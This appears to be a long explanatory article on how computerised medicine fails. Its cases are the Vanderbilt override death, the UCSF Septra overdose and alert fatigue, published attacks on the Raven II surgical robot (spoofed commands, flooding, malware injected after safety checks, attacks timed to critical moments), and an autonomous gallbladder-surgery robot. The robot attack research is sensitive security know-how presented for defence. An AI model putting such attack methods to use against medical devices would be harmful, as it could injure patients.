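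The hospital's computers held enough information to catch this error, since they contained an approved order for midazolam (Versed) and none for vecuronium. Vaught presumably thought she was bypassing a missing approval for midazolam, but the pharmacist had approved it ten minutes earlier. The override actually bypassed the requirement that the drug be ordered for this patient. That was a much bigger exception than she needed, but the cabinet used the same button to bypass either check.

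### The conviction and the dispute over blame

Vanderbilt fired Vaught in January 2018. It did not report the error to the state, and the county medical examiner declined the case, treating it as a death from a brain bleed. Federal inspectors learned of the error from an anonymous tip and visited that autumn. They criticised the hospital as well as the nurse, partly because it had not added safeguards for other paralysing drugs that staff could still take by override. The University of Florida (2022) argued that its own hospitals' procedure would have led to prompt disclosure to the medical examiner and state officials and a proper search for faults in the system.

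Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide. On March 25, 2022, a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser crime, and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received no prison time, according to a news report that Thomas (2022) cites in a statement for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.

The prosecutors argued that a trained nurse had ignored one warning after another. They counted at least ten mistakes, according to AP's *Records*, including the missed labels and the powder. In their closing argument, they denied that system failures were the issue.

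ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) is a furious reply to the verdict. It points out that the hospital let physicians order by a brand name that the manufacturer had discontinued in 2003, stocked a paralysing drug outside a sealed kit and let users find it by typing two letters. The jury heard little about this. ISMP also argued that recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and that Vaught probably had not seen one. Nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, and Murphey had received almost two dozen drugs that way in the days before her death.

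That argument is strong against the original charge, on which the jury did not convict. It is weaker against negligence, which means failing to notice a danger one should have noticed. Not reading the name on a vial is hard to excuse by that standard.

But whether Vaught was at fault is a separate question from how to prevent the next death, and ISMP has good evidence on the second. Both before and after Murphey died, it received reports of other staff typing "VE" for Versed and taking out vecuronium. PSQH's *Paralyzed by Mistakes*, a version of an ISMP article from 2016, had already counted well over 100 reports of errors with neuromuscular blockers. If staff in different hospitals make the same mistake at the same kind of screen, punishing one of them does not fix the screen.

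ISMP also feared that nurses would now hide their errors. Vaught had told the physicians about her own error as soon as a colleague noticed the vial, and prosecutors used her admissions against her. The fear is reasonable, though ISMP wrote before the sentencing and had no data on whether reporting had fallen.

The dispute returned to Nashville in August 2026. Ascension (2026) acknowledged that the pharmacy at Ascension Saint Thomas Hospital Midtown had supplied potassium phosphate instead of an anaesthetic for four joint-replacement patients. Kraus (2026) reported in *TBI investigating drug mix-up at Nashville hospital that caused catastrophic complications* that two of them were paralysed and that the state's bureau of investigation was looking into the case. This error began in the pharmacy, not at a ward cabinet. Law & Crime reported that federal inspectors blamed both "active personnel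 failures and underlying system-level failures".

### Longer searches and shorter override lists

In 2019, ISMP asked manufacturers to make users type at least five letters of a drug's name before a cabinet shows any results. At the time, Pyxis cabinets required two letters and some Omnicell cabinets required one. With five letters, typing "VERSE" cannot bring up vecuronium, which begins with "VECUR". BD preferred a search that requires only as many letters as it takes to single out one drug, while Omnicell agreed to consider the five-letter minimum. By 2020, at least one manufacturer offered it as an option. A five-letter minimum slows searches and makes more of them fail because of misspellings, which matters when a patient is in danger.

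ISMP also wanted cabinets to search brand and generic names together. This seems to me the better remedy for the Vanderbilt error, because Vaught's first search would have found midazolam and she would have had no reason to use the override.

Shortening the override list is harder. Vanderbilt took vecuronium off its list but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, because physicians may need it at once in an emergency. ISMP accepts that need but recommends keeping such drugs in sealed, clearly labelled kits. For certain drugs, it recommends that a second practitioner check the patient, drug and dose at the cabinet before anyone removes them by override. It also recommends that hospitals review overrides every day and scan barcodes wherever staff give drugs.

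Another proposal is a screen that makes the user state why they need the drug and confirm that the patient is, or will be, on a ventilator. This is better than a red warning box, which a user can dismiss without reading, but many cabinets may be unable to withhold the drug whatever the user answers. Alert fatigue also weakens any warning. *A Fatal Medication Error Involving Neuromuscular Blocking Agent* (Ro, 2025) describes a recent Pennsylvania case in which a pharmacy worker picked a neuromuscular blocker that stood next to a drug for high blood calcium. The software produced a wrong-drug alert, but somebody overrode it. The pharmacist who made the final check also missed the error, and the patient died.

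Measures that change what a user can take from the cabinet are therefore probably more reliable than extra warnings, but ISMP gives no figures for how many errors any of them prevents.

### Tubes and robots that carry drugs

Some of the machines that bring drugs to the ward have had similar security flaws. In August 2021 the security company Armis published nine flaws in the control panel of Swisslog Healthcare's Translogic system, which blows canisters of drugs, blood and laboratory samples through pneumatic tubes. The flaws, which included fixed passwords, could have let an intruder on the hospital's network take over the stations and stop or misdirect the canisters. Swisslog's update fixed eight of the nine. The ninth, which let the panel accept new software without checking its source, was left for a later release.

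In April 2022 another security company, Cynerio, disclosed five flaws in the server that controls Aethon's TUG robots, which carry drugs and supplies along hospital corridors. The worst had a severity score of 9.8 and could have let someone without a password take control of the robots. Aethon fixed them all in a new version of the software.

An attack on either system would mainly delay drugs, and staff can carry urgent ones by hand. A canister delivered to the wrong ward still has a label, so a nurse there might notice the mistake before a patient receives the drug.

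## The 2013 overdose at a fully computerised hospital

In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy at a children's hospital in San Francisco swallowed 38½ tablets of an antibiotic instead of one. Unlike the Vanderbilt case, in which the nurse bypassed a correct order in the patient's record, the order itself was wrong, and staff and machines carried it out exactly.

The hospital belongs to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Robert Wachter, who headed UCSF's division of hospital medicine, made the case the centre of his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015), with the agreement of the hospital, its staff, the boy and his mother.

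### A dose in the wrong unit

Pablo Garcia has NEMO syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections and bowel trouble. O'Reilly's *The Error*, an online extract from the book, dates his hospital admission for a routine colonoscopy to July 26. He regularly took the antibiotic Septra, and should have had a single 160 mg tablet that evening.

Physicians often calculate children's doses by weight, so the order form accepted either milligrams (mg) or milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg). The first order for Septra was in mg/kg. According to Salber's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, a pharmacist asked the physician, a trainee named Jenny Lucca, to change the order so that the dose would be 160 mg. Lucca typed 160, thinking that this was the total dose. But UCSF had set up the form to keep the unit last used, so the order became 160 mg/kg.

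The software then multiplied by the boy's weight, which must have been about 38.5 kg:

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The two 160s cancel, so the number of tablets equals the patient's weight in kilograms. The same error would give a 70 kg adult 70 times the intended dose, but a 3 kg newborn only three times. The error is therefore easiest to notice in the heaviest patients, and in a newborn it could pass for an ordinary high dose.

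### From the order to the bedside

The record system displayed warnings about the dose, and staff dismissed them. Lucca had taken the required ten hours of computer training and had used the same system in medical school. According to O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, the alerts were a constant nuisance, and even giving a feverish child Tylenol every four hours set one off.

The pharmacy approved the order. According to *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), a summary by a surgeon who blogs under that name, UCSF's investigation found that this small satellite pharmacy was too busy and its staff too easily distracted. The pharmacist had also just asked for 160, and the order now showed 160, so a quick check would have seemed to confirm that Lucca had made the change.

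A robot then packaged the tablets, and it counted them correctly. KQED's *Robots Are Now Handling Pills* describes UCSF's pill-picking robots, made by Swisslog, which also makes the pneumatic tubes with the security flaws, and suggests that robots now count pills better than trained pharmacists do. O'Reilly's *The Robot* describes technicians at the satellite pharmacy still filling some orders by hand when Wachter visited, tearing pills from strips of blister packs. A technician who had to do that 39 times would have had time to question the order. Rough Type, the blog of the technology writer Nicholas Carr, argues that a person would almost certainly have noticed the error.

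The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at the hospital for ten months and was filling in on an unfamiliar ward. She thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the first tablet, and the screen confirmed the dose, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016). Levitt wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme. His mother had also told him to expect a lot of pills before the colonoscopy, which made a cupful seem less strange.

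Garcia swallowed them all. Hours later he had a grand mal seizure, a convulsion of the whole body, and stopped breathing. He recovered.

### Checking against an order and checking the order

| Check | What it compared | Why it did not stop the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Dose warning | The order with usual doses | Staff dismissed it |
| Pharmacist's approval | The order with the patient's needs | The pharmacy was busy, and 160 was the expected number |
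| Packaging robot | The tablets with the order | They matched |
| Barcode scan | The tablets and patient with the order | They matched |
| Nurse's judgment | The dose with her experience | She accepted the scan as an answer to her doubt |

The robot and the scanner worked perfectly, but they compared the tablets with the order, so neither could detect that the order itself was wrong. A second robot and a second scanner would not have helped. The record, the packages and the screen all showed Levitt the same dose, which seemed to confirm it several times. But all three relied on one entry by Lucca, so together they were no better evidence than that entry alone. The same problem can arise when software reviews an AI agent's orders.

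Checks against the order do prevent other deaths. AHRQ PSNet describes a nurse who misread a correct order for 800 mg of phenytoin, a seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The nurse took 32 vials from three dispensing cabinets and gave two to three times the lethal dose, and the patient died within minutes. Software that compared the vials with the order would have detected 28 too many. The case also weakens Carr's argument, since this nurse collected far too many vials by hand without stopping.

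Even a check of the order can fail if it relies on bad data. In another case on AHRQ PSNet, a 17-month-old's record gave a weight of 25 kg, and the child was prescribed double doses until the mother noticed the mistake. As with the heparin order described earlier, the dose per kilogram would have looked normal. Garcia's order was far too high by any measure, so the software detected it, but the people who saw the warning did not take it seriously.

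### Why clinicians dismiss warnings

Clinicians override most drug warnings, as Lucca did. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of warnings that two drugs may interact. Clinicians overrode an average of 79.8% of these warnings, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Override rates may be higher for dose warnings, the kind involved in the UCSF overdose. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review, gives a range of 82% to 96.8%.

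A high override rate does not prove carelessness. In the 2020 review, evaluators judged between 43.9% and 88.8% of the overrides of dose warnings to be appropriate. The warnings are often poor. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a US government review from 2024, cites studies in which between 8% and 83% of drug warnings were clinically relevant. At the 8% rate, a physician who dismissed every warning unread would be right 92 times in 100. This habit saves time almost every day, but it can also lead a physician to dismiss a serious warning, such as the one about 38½ tablets.

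Researchers usually blame alert fatigue, but they rarely measure it directly. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to identify alert fatigue. Most counted warnings or overrides instead. Ray and colleagues point out that clinicians might also override a warning because they misjudge the danger or because its design is confusing, and that fewer warnings would fix neither problem. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known baseline. By that standard, nobody can say how much of the 79.8% is due to fatigue.

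There is some evidence that the number of alerts affects how nurses respond to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and reported being less vigilant, than those who received fewer than ten. But the study compared different nurses at one point in time, and those with the most alerts may also have had the sickest patients or the heaviest workload.

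### Trusting the machine over one's own doubt

Levitt's decision is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Wachter told The World that people defer to technology because they are used to its "being righter than we are".

The clearest experiment comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

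The experiment used simulated suggestions, so it shows how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, but not how often a real product misleads them. A mammogram is also more ambiguous than a cup of 39 tablets.

A second experiment is closer to Levitt's position because most of the participants were nurses and they could register their doubts. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, published in October 2026, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones, which suggests that unease is not enough to make people refuse. But the same article cites a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and mostly trusted their own judgment. They were specialists looking at images in their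 own field, whereas Levitt was on a ward she did not know.

People also defer more to a machine when its output is hard to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a September 2026 review. The easiest way for Levitt to check the dose was to use the scanner, but it could only compare the dose with the order. A better check meant interrupting a busy colleague. UCSF's investigation found that the hospital's culture, like that of most hospitals, may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer.

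### Electronic ordering still prevents errors

Wachter does not want hospitals to return to paper. He told AHRQ PSNet that he would not go to a hospital without electronic records, computerised ordering or barcoding, and that getting a drug to a patient in a paper system could take up to 50 steps. Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026) reports that he is now cautiously optimistic about AI and sees signs that health care has learned from its earlier mistakes with technology.

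Randomised trials support him, though the benefit is modest. Colin, Octaviany and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions*, pooled nine trials and found a 15% lower risk of medication errors than with usual care. Their original set of 12 trials gave a 30% reduction, but they removed three because the results varied so widely. The risk of injury from drugs was 23% lower, a difference that chance could explain. The trials also tested different kinds of intervention. One of the nine tested an online course for physicians, and only one of the original 12 tested barcode scanning, to catch technicians' dispensing errors rather than nurses' errors at the bedside.

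Less rigorous studies report larger effects. AHRQ cites an overview of reviews in which errors fell by 54% to 92%, but most of the underlying studies had no control group. It also cites an analysis in which errors in giving drugs fell by 23% after hospitals installed electronic medication systems, with no significant effect on harm to patients. Upgrading an existing system also seems to help. Improvements such as barcode scanning, patient verification and closer monitoring by pharmacists cut the odds of an error by 15% and of an injury by 18%.

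Few errors injure anyone, so a study needs very many patients to detect a change in injuries, which probably explains much of the gap between the evidence on errors and the evidence on harm. But computerised ordering might also replace many small errors with a few very large ones, and the total number of errors would still fall. In studies that AHRQ cites, ordering systems caused errors in 0.3% to 6.3% of prescriptions. The review excluded patients under 18, partly because their doses often depend on weight, so its figures do not cover the kind of order that injured Garcia.

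In his interview, Wachter discussed another count, in which researchers attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to technology. He thought this was too low, because a hospital might not blame the software when a physician ignores an alert after getting 57 others that day.

### UCSF's response and possible remedies

UCSF investigated the overdose and allowed Wachter to publish what it found, which few hospitals would have done. Its children's hospitals still have a problem with drug errors. In *Medication Error Reduction*, a later internal proposal, Willoughby and Nguyen write that errors with drugs and fluids are the largest group of incidents that staff report there. The hospitals had set up a task force and planned two major measures to reduce these errors. Staff may also have become more willing to report errors, so a large number of reports doesn't show whether patients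 are less safe than in 2013.

Wachter concluded that hospitals could fix many of these problems without waiting for the software's manufacturer. The problem with the unit on the order form, for example, lay in how UCSF's system was configured. Leaving the unit blank until the physician chose one would have removed this source of error. Showing the total in tablets beside the entry would help with other mistakes too, because "38.5 tablets" is much harder to overlook than "160 mg/kg".

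Hospitals can also cut the number of trivial warnings. AHRQ describes a comparison of two commercial products on the same patients. The product that used more of each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was better at identifying real problems.

For the most dangerous orders, blocking works better than warning. AHRQ cites two trials of alerts about drugs that are unsafe with the blood thinner warfarin. An alert that physicians could easily dismiss had no clear effect, while one that was almost impossible to override cut the odds of prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Septra) by 88%. Blocking an order can delay treatment for a patient who needs an unusual combination or dose. But nobody needs 38½ tablets of Septra at once, so a hard limit at ten times the usual dose would have stopped Lucca's order with very little risk of blocking a correct one.

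## Experiments in attacking a surgical robot

A hospital can set a maximum dose for a drug, but a surgical robot's software has no comparable figure for a safe movement. A cut of the same length may be what the surgeon intends or may open an artery, depending on where the blade is. The software can limit how fast and how far the arms move, but otherwise it has to rely on the commands it receives.

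Researchers at two American universities have tested what happens when someone other than the operator interferes with the commands sent to a surgical robot. They used the Raven II, a two-armed research robot developed at the University of Washington. Its operator sits at a separate console, which sends small changes in position, rotation and grip over a network, and the robot's control software updates the motors 1,000 times a second. The FDA had not approved the robot for use on patients, according to the university.

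### Delayed, altered and replaced commands

In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci, Herron and colleagues connected an attacking computer to the network between the console and the robot. Their 20 participants, all engineering students, moved rubber blocks across a pegboard in a simplified version of a standard test for surgeons. Each experiment involved only some of the students.

When the attacking computer discarded 55% of the commands at random, the robot still worked but gripping became difficult. At 90% it was almost unusable. Delays also slowed the three participants, who took 33 to 65 seconds to finish the task without any delay and 72 to 745 seconds with delays of up to 0.7 seconds. Bonaci and colleagues put the average slowdown at a factor of five, but the times they list give a factor of nearly seven. With only three participants, neither figure is precise; under one pattern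 of delay, one participant finished in 87 seconds and another took 555.

The researchers also altered commands on their way to the robot. A single false change of grip could disrupt the task, while changes to the arms' position were the hardest to notice. Five participants knew that an attack might come but not when, and all finished the task. They adapted within a second and a half, even when the attack completely inverted the arms' movements. Random combinations of changes made people drop blocks or move the arms out of the permitted area.

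A blade beside an artery could injure a patient before the surgeon had adapted, whereas a dropped block does no harm. The researchers defend their use of students by citing evidence that surgeons and non-surgeons perform similarly on simple robotic tasks after practice. That is reasonable for moving blocks, but it is little help in predicting how an experienced surgeon would react if the robot moved strangely inside a patient.

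Finally, the researchers sent their own commands, and the robot obeyed them and ignored the operator's. The robot accepted valid commands from any source. Bonaci and colleagues thought this was almost certainly an oversight and easy to fix.

### Encryption and the emergency stop

Encryption makes messages unreadable to outsiders. Authentication, which B. Braun's pumps also lacked, lets the robot confirm who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. Using both would have prevented most of the altered and replaced commands.

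Encrypting the robot's traffic seems to take little computing power. When Bonaci and colleagues did it on an ordinary computer, memory use rose by about 3,000 kilobytes and the processor was not noticeably busier. They did not report how much delay this added to each command, which matters more to a surgeon, but the light load suggests that it was small. They expected more trouble with video because there is so much of it, and the University of Washington warned of unacceptable delays in delicate operations. Such delays are probably less of a concern now than in 2015, since ordinary phones can encrypt video calls in real time.

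Neither measure can stop messages from arriving late. In *Experimental Analysis of Denial-of-Service Attacks on Teleoperated Robotic Systems*, Bonaci, Yan and colleagues (2015) flooded the network with false messages while six students used the robot to move blocks. The researchers set the heaviest flood at the most the robot could handle without stopping. The average movement took 4.8 seconds without an attack and 7.0 seconds under that flood.

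The researchers also report a tenfold fall in an index of performance, but that figure is unreliable. Before calculating it, they discarded all times more than half a standard deviation above the average or more than one standard deviation below it. In normally distributed data, this rule would remove nearly half the measurements.

The Raven II has an emergency stop that halts it when a command would move an arm too fast or too far. This protects the patient from a violent movement, but it also gave the attackers an easy way to end an operation, because one unacceptable command stopped the robot and repeating it kept anyone from restarting it. Removing the emergency stop would make the robot more dangerous, so it is better to reject commands from unknown senders before they can trigger the stop. Bonaci and colleagues also proposed an alarm for a second stream of commands, and a cap on how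 many commands the robot carries out per second, because a sudden burst could make the arms jerk.

### Harmful commands inside the control computer

Encrypting the link does not help if the attacker has already compromised the computer that decrypts the commands. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) assumed that an attacker had entered the hospital's network and installed malicious software on the robot's control computer. They argued that this was "quite probable" in hospitals of the time, but their experiments tested only what could happen afterwards.

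The Raven II's software compares each motor command with fixed limits before sending it. The malicious software changed commands after this check, and only while the operator's foot was on the pedal that activates the arms. The arms jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and the robot then went into an emergency stop. In a few cases the jump broke the robot's cables. The dose limits on B. Braun's pump had a similar weakness.

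Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore designed a detector that predicts what a command will do before the motors carry it out. It uses the arm's current state, the next command and the physics of the motors and joints to calculate where the arm will be a millisecond later. To save time, the calculation covers only the three of the seven joints that contribute most to the position of the tool's tip. It takes about 0.011 milliseconds of the one millisecond available.

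The detector then compares the predicted motion with thresholds taken from 600 normal runs. It raises an alarm only if the motor's speed, the motor's acceleration and the joint's speed are all abnormal, which reduces false alarms. The software can then hold the arm in its last safe position or stop the robot. On advice from surgeons, the researchers wanted to catch any jump of more than one millimetre within one or two milliseconds.

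They compared the detector with the robot's existing safeguards in 3,286 simulated runs.

| Commands under attack | Safeguard | Harmful cases detected | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's commands | Existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| Operator's commands | Prediction of movement | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| Motor commands | Existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |
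| Motor commands | Prediction of movement | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |

The detector's main improvement over the existing checks was finding many more of the harmful cases, and it could do so before the arm moved. The article emphasises the detector's average accuracy of 90%, but the existing checks were nearly as accurate.

The false alarms are a serious drawback. If one operation in 10,000 were under attack and the detector raised a false alarm in 12% of the others, it would interrupt about 1,200 normal operations for every one under attack. The true number might be much lower, because the 12% comes from runs in which the researchers had interfered with the commands, sometimes too weakly to do harm. But after many false alarms, surgeons would probably start to dismiss them, as physicians do with drug warnings.

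*Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a more recent experiment on the Raven II, deals with this problem more directly. It sets a rate of alarms that surgery could accept and measures the smallest wrong movement a monitor can detect at that rate. This measurement is more useful to a hospital than overall accuracy, and it will matter even more for robots that choose their own movements, since no surgeon will be steering them when the monitor misses something.

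### Malware that waits for a critical moment

The software in the 2016 experiments could act whenever the pedal was down, even if the instrument was still far from the patient. In *Smart Malware that Uses Leaked Control Data of Robotic Applications*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2019) wrote malware that used the instrument's position to time its attack. It recorded the path of the instrument's tip and looked for clusters of recorded positions, because a surgeon's instrument spends much of its time where the surgeon is operating.

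The researchers ran the whole experiment in simulation to avoid damaging the robot. They counted a trigger as successful if the tip was within ten millimetres of the target. In the hardest of three simulated operations, the malware triggered at a bad moment 3.2% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the earlier pedal-based method.

Once triggered, it corrupted the data that the robot used to calculate force feedback, the resistance an operator feels through the hand controllers. The simulated instrument then went through the surface of an object that the resistance should have kept it out of. Chung and colleagues produced one such case by deleting 90% of the points in the robot's depth image, which they acknowledged was unrealistic.

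The researchers had no recordings of real operations, so they invented the instrument's paths, and for the demonstration they replaced a model heart with a box. They tuned the malware by trial and error while knowing where the target was, which an attacker would not know. The da Vinci, the best-known commercial surgical robot, did not offer force feedback at the time, so this particular attack could not have worked on it.

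Staff may suspect tampering if an attack causes repeated failures, but a single failure at a critical moment looks like an accident.

As a defence, the researchers built a safety module that looks for signs that an intruder's program has replaced a genuine one. If it finds them, it cuts off the commands and can return the robot to a safe position, which in the experiment was its starting position. In a real operation, that movement could tear tissue that an instrument was holding. A newer version of the underlying robot software removes the weaknesses the malware exploited, but developers have to rewrite their programs for it and configure its security features correctly.

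### How far the results apply to commercial robots

Hospitals had installed more than 11,000 da Vinci systems by the end of 2025, and surgeons had used them for over 20 million procedures, according to *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026). The network attacks on the Raven II are weak evidence of the risk in most of those operations, because a da Vinci normally has its console in the same room as the patient, on a private connection. An intruder on the hospital's network therefore cannot simply intercept the surgeon's commands. The University of Washington itself said that this would make the attacks much harder.

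It is less clear whether the attack on the control computer could work on a commercial robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues studied public documents about the da Vinci and concluded that the Raven II has the typical control and safety mechanisms of such robots. But a similar general design doesn't mean that commercial robots have the same flaw, and this is hard for outsiders to check because manufacturers keep their software closed.

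An attacker would also need access to the robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite a study of hospital equipment by the American health system Essentia Health, which found that firewalls protecting surgical robots could crash during a routine security scan and leave the robots open to unauthorised access. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* lists software updates and live internet connections during operations among possible weak points. Manufacturers keep adding features that need such connections, including remote training and consultation. *Protecting procedural care* warns that these features bring new vulnerabilities and that a single attack might reach several robots.

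Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci, publishes security advisories. In February 2025 it examined two newly disclosed flaws in SonicWall network-security equipment, one of which let an intruder bypass the login. Intuitive's *Product Vulnerability Reporting* states that neither had any impact, which is reassuring about those two flaws, although this is the manufacturer's own assessment.

Intruders have broken into the office networks of companies that make surgical robots. At Intuitive, an intruder used an employee's compromised access to obtain customers' contact details and data about employees and the company. MedTech Dive reported that Intuitive's da Vinci robot was not affected. In April 2026, intruders spent almost a week in the corporate network of Medtronic, which makes a rival robot, and may have copied patients' health information and Social Security numbers. Medtronic said the breach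 did not affect the safety or functioning of its devices, according to SC Media's *Medtronic warns patients of data exposure following April cyberattack* (2026).

Stealing a customer list does not give an intruder control of a surgical robot, although news reports can make such a breach sound like an attack on one. To reach a robot, the intruder would need to get from the office network to the systems that build or distribute the robot's software, or to those that technicians use for remote service. Neither company reported that this had happened.

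Surgeons who use robots to replace joints have reached a similar view. In *Cybersecurity is imperative in robotic arthroplasty*, Bagaria, Vaishya and colleagues (2026) consider the direct threat during an operation low. They treat that year's cyberattack, apparently the one on the manufacturer Stryker, as a warning that attacks can disrupt hospitals' work.

### Malfunctions during operations

Ordinary faults have a much longer record. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), a study that Homa Alemzadeh also led, examined 10,624 reports that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013 about surgical robots and their instruments. The reports covered 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. From 2007 on, the rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 procedures.

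In 1,104 cases, about a tenth of the total, the surgical team had to interrupt the procedure. Most often they finished it without the robot, but sometimes they restarted the system or postponed the operation. Hospitals have therefore already dealt with the kind of interruption an attacker could cause by abusing the emergency stop. The outcome depends on whether the team can quickly remove the instruments and continue by another method.

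As with the reports on pumps, a report does not prove that the robot caused the problem, and hospitals fail to report many problems. The figures are also old, and today's robots differ from those of 2013. If the rate had stayed the same, the da Vinci's 20 million procedures would have produced about 17,000 reports of injury or death, but this is only a rough guide to scale. Manufacturers still find faults that need correcting. A recall of the Versius robot began on June 9, 2026, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Versius Surgical System US* (2026).

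Alemzadeh and colleagues point out that malfunctions have caused unexpected movements that tore or perforated patients' tissue. As with infusion pumps, tampering could be mistaken for such a fault. It seems very unlikely that tampering caused more than a handful of the reported cases, because an attacker would need access, detailed knowledge of a closed system and a motive to injure a patient. To tell an attack from a fault, the manufacturer would need a record of both the surgeon's commands and the commands that reached the motors, stored where malicious software on the control computer could not change it.

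### Operating from another city or country

The Raven II results are much more relevant when the surgeon is far away, because the commands then cross a network that the hospital does not fully control. In September 2001 a surgeon in New York operated on a patient in Strasbourg with a robot called Zeus, and in 2005 a da Vinci robot linked California with Cincinnati and Denver, as Bonaci and colleagues recount.

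Distance alone causes little delay over optical fibre. New York and Strasbourg are about 6,200 kilometres apart, and light travels through fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second. A command therefore takes at least 31 milliseconds to cross, and the surgeon sees its effect after 62 milliseconds at the earliest. Real cables take longer routes, and processing the video adds further delay. A connection through a satellite in geostationary orbit, nearly 36,000 kilometres up, takes about half a second for the round trip.

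In Bonaci and colleagues' pegboard test, adding about 100 milliseconds of delay in each direction made the three participants take roughly two and a half times as long. Practice may reduce the effect, since the students in the flooding experiment appeared to get better at working with a disrupted connection. But a surgeon who has learned to allow for a steady delay may still overshoot when it suddenly changes, and an attacker may be able to change the delay without being able to read or alter the encrypted commands.

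*Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* tells manufacturers to assume that the network between the surgeon and the robot may fail or come under attack at any time. The robot must have failsafes that protect the patient. The network provider has to keep each robot's traffic separate from that of other users, use codes that reveal any alteration of the data, and protect the connection against floods of traffic, congestion and equipment failures.

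This division of work makes sense because a manufacturer can make its robot reject false commands but cannot repair a broken cable. By comparison, *The legal and ethical considerations in cross-border telesurgical procedures* emphasizes the theft of patient data and recommends strong encryption, which would protect the patient's privacy but would not keep the connection working.

The University of Washington team has also proposed recognising surgeons by how they handle the controls. If the pattern suddenly changed, the system would warn that somebody else might be in control. This could catch an intruder who had stolen a surgeon's password, but a surgeon dealing with unexpected bleeding might also move unusually and set off the alarm.

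When the connection fails, a failsafe can stop the arms but cannot finish the operation. Somebody beside the patient has to be able to remove the instruments, control any bleeding and either complete the procedure or close the wound. A large hospital that brings in a distant specialist can have its own surgeon standing by. On a battlefield or in a disaster area, where researchers hope remote surgery will be most useful, the network is most likely to fail and there may be no surgeon to take over.

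## Surgical systems guided by machine learning

A surgeon chooses every movement of a da Vinci robot, and the software only adjusts it. Researchers are now training software to choose the movements itself. They use machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Manufacturers have also added machine learning to navigation systems, which show surgeons where their instruments are. Either kind of system can injure a patient without any attacker if its software misinterprets the surgical site.

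### Gallbladder surgery on pig organs

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen et al., July 2025) describes how a da Vinci robot at Johns Hopkins University carried out part of a gallbladder removal with no surgeon at the controls. An artery and a duct that carries bile connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. A surgeon closes each with clips, cuts it and then frees the organ from the liver. The robot did only the clipping and cutting, which the team divided into 17 steps.

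SRT-H consists of two models. Every three seconds, the upper model uses the five latest images from the main camera to produce an instruction in words, such as "grab gallbladder". It also produces a correction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs correcting. The flag determines whether the lower model receives the instruction or the correction. The lower model combines that text with images from the main camera and two cameras on the robot's wrists to generate roughly the next two seconds of movement.

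Both models learned by imitation from about 17 hours of recordings of people operating the robot on 34 pig gallbladders, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then recovered, to give the models examples of correcting mistakes.

The team then tested the robot on eight gallbladders not used in training. It completed all 17 steps on all eight without anyone taking over the controls. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. In one recording on the team's web page for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier was heading for both tubes until the upper model redirected it to one. The upper model picked the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time, so the robot presumably sometimes needed more than one attempt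 to recover.

People still loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a surgical nurse would. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. For that comparison, the researchers altered the robot's instruments so that they did not clip or cut, which let the robot and the surgeon operate on the same tissue.

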